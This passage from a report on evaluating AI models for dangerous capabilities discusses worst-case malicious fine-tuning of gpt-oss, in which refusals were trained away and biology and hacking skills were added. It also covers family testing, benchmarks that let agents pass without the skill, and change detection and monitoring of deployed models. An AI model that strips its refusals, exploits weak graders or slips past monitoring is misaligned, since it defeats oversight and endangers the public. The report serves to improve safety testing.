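The researchers imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million but less than $10 million. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to find mistakes, including some planted by another model, in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent breaks into software to find a hidden piece of text. They then tested the results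 on challenges left out of the training, mock networks, and biology questions, some from the nonprofit SecureBio.

OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because the worst-case version did worse overall than o3, but the margin was narrow. The worst-case version slightly beat o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and the two were about equal on average across SecureBio's four tests. The comparison also depends on OpenAI having correctly placed o3 below its threshold for high risk.

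A single family test could save a lot of money when there are many versions. If the malicious fine-tuning costs $5 million and the full suite costs $1 million, the family test costs $6 million, as much as testing six versions separately. Testing 1,000 versions separately would cost $1 billion.

A margin between the worst-case score and the danger threshold could also determine when the next test is due:

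Time until retest = (threshold − worst-case score − allowance for error) / expected gain per quarter

Suppose the threshold is 60 points, the worst version scores 45, testers allow 6 points for error, and better tools and training methods are likely to add 3 points a quarter. The result remains valid for three quarters. If the expected gain doubles, it remains valid for only a quarter and a half. The expected gain is the least certain of these figures because progress can come in jumps.

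A family test misses any adaptation that the testers didn't think of or couldn't carry out well. It also covers a continually learning model only while the model's total further training stays below the amount the testers tried. Cursor's Composer, which keeps training on real use, might exceed that amount quickly.

The method is also strict, because if the worst version is dangerous, the whole family fails, including a hospital's harmless model for summarizing records. The developer of a closed model can make the worst plausible version less dangerous by limiting what customers may fine-tune it on, but not after releasing the weights. The EU code's exemption for models that are similarly safe to an earlier one saves money in much the same way, but it compares finished models rather than the worst versions someone could make from them.

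### Sharing results

Hugging Face promotes Every Eval Ever, a common format for publishing detailed results, so that testers can reuse them instead of paying to run the same tests again. The company argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than "every compression technique combined".

Using every result twice halves the cost of testing, while dropping the easiest and hardest agent tasks cut the number of tasks by 63 percent overall. The case for sharing results is stronger for tests in which an agent has to train new models, because researchers have found no general way to shorten them. Sharing also doesn't throw away any information. The two methods can be combined, and halving a bill that has already fallen by 63 percent leaves 18.5 percent of the original.

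Governments could reduce the cost of repeated testing by accepting a common suite of evaluations. If three governments each required a separate $1 million suite, a developer would pay $3 million per model. If they accepted one common suite and each spent $100,000 checking it, the total would fall to $1.3 million. No regulator appears to have formally agreed to accept another's evaluations of frontier models.

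One obstacle is that results may not carry over from one set-up to another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that typical agreement between scaffolds on the ranking of the same models ranged from 0.15 to 0.85, depending on the benchmark. A regulator interested in an agent with better tools might therefore need to repeat the test. Detailed records of a successful biological or cyber test could also help an attacker, so governments would have to share them in secret. If three governments rely on one flawed test, none is likely to discover the flaw.

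### Automated graders and monitoring

Software can take over some of the experts' work. In PaperBench, automated grading costs $66 per attempt, while an expert who took 30 hours at $150 an hour would cost $4,500. A simpler variant of PaperBench doesn't run the agent's code, which lowers the cost of testing one agent from about $9,500 to $4,200. However, this variant doesn't show whether the code works.

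Automated grading can be badly wrong. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the tasks in the original version of an airline customer-service benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cites a review that found seven of ten widely used agent benchmarks either let an agent pass without the relevant skill or gave credit for wrong answers. On a dangerous capability test, giving a model credit it didn't earn wastes money on an unnecessary full suite. Missing a real success is worse because it lets a dangerous version through.

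A regulator could skip scheduled retests for models that haven't changed, and checking for changes can cost almost nothing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) describes a method that sends a model the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. If the average probabilities shift by more than chance would explain, something has changed. Hourly checks cost $0.14 a year per model, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. Checking 4,000 models hourly would cost $560 a year.

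Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Every method had more difficulty detecting a common, cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Only 23 percent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, return the probabilities the method needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) looks for changes using only the access an ordinary user has.

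An alarm shows that the model or the equipment running it has changed, not that the model has become dangerous. Composer can get a new version as often as every five hours, so the alarm would go off almost constantly. It would also miss improvements an agent makes through stored memory, because the test prompt doesn't include the user's notes. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of these shortcuts that measures dangerous capabilities in a widely used model as it keeps learning.

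Monitoring how a model behaves with customers can reveal more. Cursor noticed Composer's habit of asking clarifying questions this way, but only after customers already had that version. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes combining occasional deep assessments with reviews after major changes and constant automated monitoring. Each audit finding would state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically if any of them stopped being met. For a continually learning model, one condition could be that its further training stays below the amount that testers tried in the worst-case version. The developer could check this at almost no cost, because it already knows how much computation its training uses.
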